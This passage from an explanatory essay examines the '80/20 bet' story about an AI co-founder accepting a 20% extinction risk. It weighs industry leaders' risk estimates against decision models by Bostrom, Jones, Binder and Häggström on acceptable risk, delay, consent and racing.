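Harris correctly told Bartlett that Elon Musk had given "the same number" to Joe Rogan. Deccan Herald's *Social Security, sex robots, Elon Musk veers off script with Joe Rogan* reports that Musk gave AI an 80% chance of a "good outcome" and a 20% chance of "annihilation". But Musk was making a forecast, which doesn't mean he would take the bet, since someone can put extinction risk at 20% and want everybody to stop. The matching figure also doesn't help identify the co-founder, because the odds were already in the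 question the co-founder was asked.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". People often quote this as an extinction estimate, but his words could also cover disasters that most people survive. Royle (2026) adds "(i.e., our existence)" to the forecast in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, which narrows Amodei's meaning.

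These figures reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Hubinger also said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, under human control. The argument that followed was about p(doom), an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, which often but not always means extinction.

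Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such figures and that a percentage makes a guess sound scientific. She has a point, since there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. But the lack of data is also a reason to doubt anyone who puts the risk close to zero. Her article also shows how easily these estimates change when they are repeated. She quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and then gives the deadline as 2030.

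Some leaders refuse to give a number. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Royle in August 2026 that the risk is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be "just me guessing". She is equally doubtful about forecasts of a world without work or money, so she would presumably question both halves of the 80/20 bet. Sam Altman said in 2015, as he was co-founding OpenAI, that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but in 2023 he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he now thinks AI probably won't kill everyone but doesn't rule it out.

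Other executives have dismissed the danger. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos called the idea "overhyped" in 2018, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Their views may have changed since then, but an executive who sees almost no risk can build AI at full speed without accepting anything like the 80/20 bet.

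### Accepting the risk, and reasons for building anyway

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is one of the few people who have said publicly how much extinction risk they would accept. In a 2023 blog post he called this limit his "Faust parameter" and set it at 2%, a tenth of the risk in the 80/20 story. He argued that AI might save humanity from other dangers.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, came close to the co-founder's reasoning without giving odds. He has called AI an "existential risk", meaning that it could harm or kill very many people. In a 2024 essay in *The Economist*, he wrote that AI could raise the baseline of human wealth and well-being, and that "just that possibility itself demands that we pursue it".

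Leaders more often give reasons for building AI. In 2019 Altman said that "technology happens because it is possible". Musk suggested to Rogan that he had gone into AI to build a system with better priorities than its rivals. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a chain of such motives in which DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. A founder could have any of these reasons without thinking that a 20% risk of extinction is acceptable.

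The public record therefore makes the 80/20 story plausible. Prominent people in the industry believe in odds of this size and keep building, and Schmidt has said in print that the mere possibility of great benefits obliges us to go ahead. But none of them describes being offered 80/20 odds and choosing to accelerate, so their statements don't confirm the story.

By contrast, Altman, Amodei and Musk all joined calls for a slowdown in September 2026, according to *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026). Altman also said that safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Lennard suspects that such warnings conveniently draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. If she is right, executives' public statements, whether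 alarmed or calm, are a poor guide to what they believe in private.

### The arithmetic of the bet

Whether the bet is a good one doesn't depend on who accepted it. Give extinction a value of 0, the present world a value of 1 and utopia a value of U. Accelerating has an expected value of

0.8 × U + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8U.

This is better than keeping the present world if 0.8U is greater than 1, which means U must be greater than 1.25, so utopia would have to be more than a quarter better than life now. Many people would think any real utopia would be at least that much better, which may be why the choice can seem obvious.

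The scenario leaves out the option of building the same technology later and more safely. Suppose waiting cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 5% but loses a share d of utopia's value, U, for example because some people die before it arrives. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × (1 − d) × U, which is more than the 0.8U from going ahead now whenever d is less than about 16%. U cancels out, so the size of utopia's value is no reason to hurry if people can still reach it after a delay.

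The calculation assumes that the probabilities are known, that there are only two outcomes, and that a large enough prize can make up for a 20% chance of losing everything. It also depends on whose lives count. If only people alive today matter, a long delay is bad because many of them would die before utopia arrived. If future generations matter too, extinction would also prevent them from ever living, and a few decades of delay would be a small part of a future that could last for thousands of centuries. On that view, waiting is better in almost every case where it makes extinction less likely.

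### The case for accepting a high risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for warning about extinction, gives the most detailed argument for taking large risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares AI development to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically, as it might with superintelligence.

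In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, their risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that everyone dies at launch, launching raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so when x is below about 97%. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, and the 80/20 bet would still pass.

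But a gamble can raise average life expectancy and still be terrible. At a 96% risk, life expectancy rises to 56 years, but everybody almost certainly dies. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He therefore also considers models in which extra years become less valuable as a life gets longer, which makes more caution optimal.

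Bostrom's models also allow for waiting, and then they support the co-founder less than the 97% figure suggests. With his mortality figures, people alive today would benefit on average from waiting up to about seven years if the delay cut the risk from 20% to 5%. Under his formula for the best launch date, with a starting risk of 20%, launching immediately is best only if safety research reduces the remaining risk by less than about 9% a year. If research reduces it by 20% a year, the best delay is a little over three years, by which point the risk is about 10%. So even someone who cares only about people now alive needs to know how quickly safety is improving before choosing to accelerate.

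Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study a system capable of AGI. He advises moving quickly toward that capability and then being ready to pause before full deployment, perhaps for months or a few years. A co-founder who meant to accelerate and then pause would be roughly following this advice, but Harris's account mentions no pause.

*Optimal timing for superintelligence* leaves future generations for later work and does not prescribe a policy. In a comment on a version posted to the forum LessWrong, someone who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance" overall. In earlier work, Bostrom found that very long delays can be best if future people count.

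### How good utopia would have to be

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches more cautious conclusions in some cases because he considers how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already comfortable. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, six times what an average person consumes in a year. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. The model implies that society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because growth is ten times the risk.

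How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (log utility), society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption then grows 55-fold, with a cumulative extinction risk of about one in three. At a yearly risk of 2%, the best choice in the same model is to stop at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. Nobody knows the real risk, and the model's answer depends heavily on it.

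His second model is closer to the 80/20 bet because people face the extinction risk once, when they adopt the technology. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. Its first column measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, and a number close to 1 means almost log utility.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth, same lifespans | Infinite wealth, same lifespans | 10% growth, life expectancy doubled to 200 |
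|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At the two higher levels of risk aversion, a 20% risk is far too high to accept for wealth alone, because well-being then has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already fairly near it. When risk aversion is 2, even infinite wealth gives a U, as calculated earlier, of only about 1.08, short of the 1.25 needed. Doubling life expectancy raises the acceptable risk above 20% because longer lives directly offset the chance of dying. A defender of the 80/20 bet therefore has to say what utopia contains, since a cure for aging might justify the risk even if abundance alone might not.

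In Jones's model, weighing the future more heavily pushes the acceptable risk toward zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but the acceptable risk can exceed 90% if it does, because many future generations would enjoy the extra years. He leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer. Like Bostrom, he also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to recover or have descendants, and he notes that this view could justify a lower acceptable risk.

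A builder may also face a better bet than everyone else. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. A co-founder who expects wealth, fame or power from success has still more reason to gamble, so his willingness is weak evidence that the bet is good for others.

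### Risking other people's lives

Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, begins with a taxi driver who reaches an opening drawbridge and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström acknowledges that AI could bring much larger benefits, but it also endangers 8 billion people instead of four. Unlike the driver, AI developers are not asking the people they put at risk.

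He accepts some risk, since ordinary life is never free of it. He doesn't give his own limit, but he believes the current risk of extinction is a double-digit percentage, far above that limit. He wants AI companies to show that the risk is small before they release a system, instead of leaving critics to prove that it is large. He warns against applying a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. At the 20% risk in the 80/20 bet, four releases would be enough, so the bet looks much worse if it has to be repeated.

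Harris objected to the story because "we didn't consent". Bostrom's comparison with surgery raises the same problem, since a surgeon normally needs the patient's agreement. But Häggström recognizes that medical consent can't simply be extended to the whole world, because almost no large project could go ahead if each person had a veto. He asks instead for democratic consent, from voters who understand the danger and have had a chance to make it a central election issue. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

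A defender of the bet could answer that nobody consented to the present death rate either. A majority that chose to wait would also be deciding for people too old or ill to survive the delay, whose interests, as Bostrom points out, favor an earlier launch. Their deaths count against waiting, but a decision to wait can be reversed, unlike extinction. The objection about consent also applies even if the odds are good. If Bostrom's calculations were right, they would be a reason to let the public decide, but they wouldn't entitle a co-founder to take the bet on everyone's behalf.

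### Does the race change the answer?

A company might reply that it never faces the 80/20 bet as Harris described it, because it can decide only whether to keep developing AI itself and can't make the world safe by stopping. If it stops, a rival may build the same system a few months later with less care, so the world gains little time and may end up in more danger. This argument has some force, and a company that quits also gives up its influence over how others build AI.

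However, the fear that quitting would be useless is only a reason to keep up with rivals. It doesn't justify accelerating, which pushes them to go faster too. This fear also wasn't the reason the co-founder gave in Harris's story.

The argument can also be self-fulfilling. According to The Singju Post, Harris told Bartlett that when builders and investors all believe the race is inevitable, their belief "co-creates the inevitability". Häggström accepts that "if we don't do it, then someone else will" helps explain what companies do, but he denies that it excuses them. He compares acting on it to always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying but both would do better if they cooperated. His history of the companies supports this view, since founders who distrusted the existing builders kept adding new competitors.

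If the companies would all prefer to go slower, the remedy is an agreement that binds them all, and the September 2026 calls for a slowdown suggest that several of their leaders might want one. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could drive research underground or into the military, or become permanent. But he thinks a leading company could use its lead to take extra precautions, and that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest computing centres are idle.
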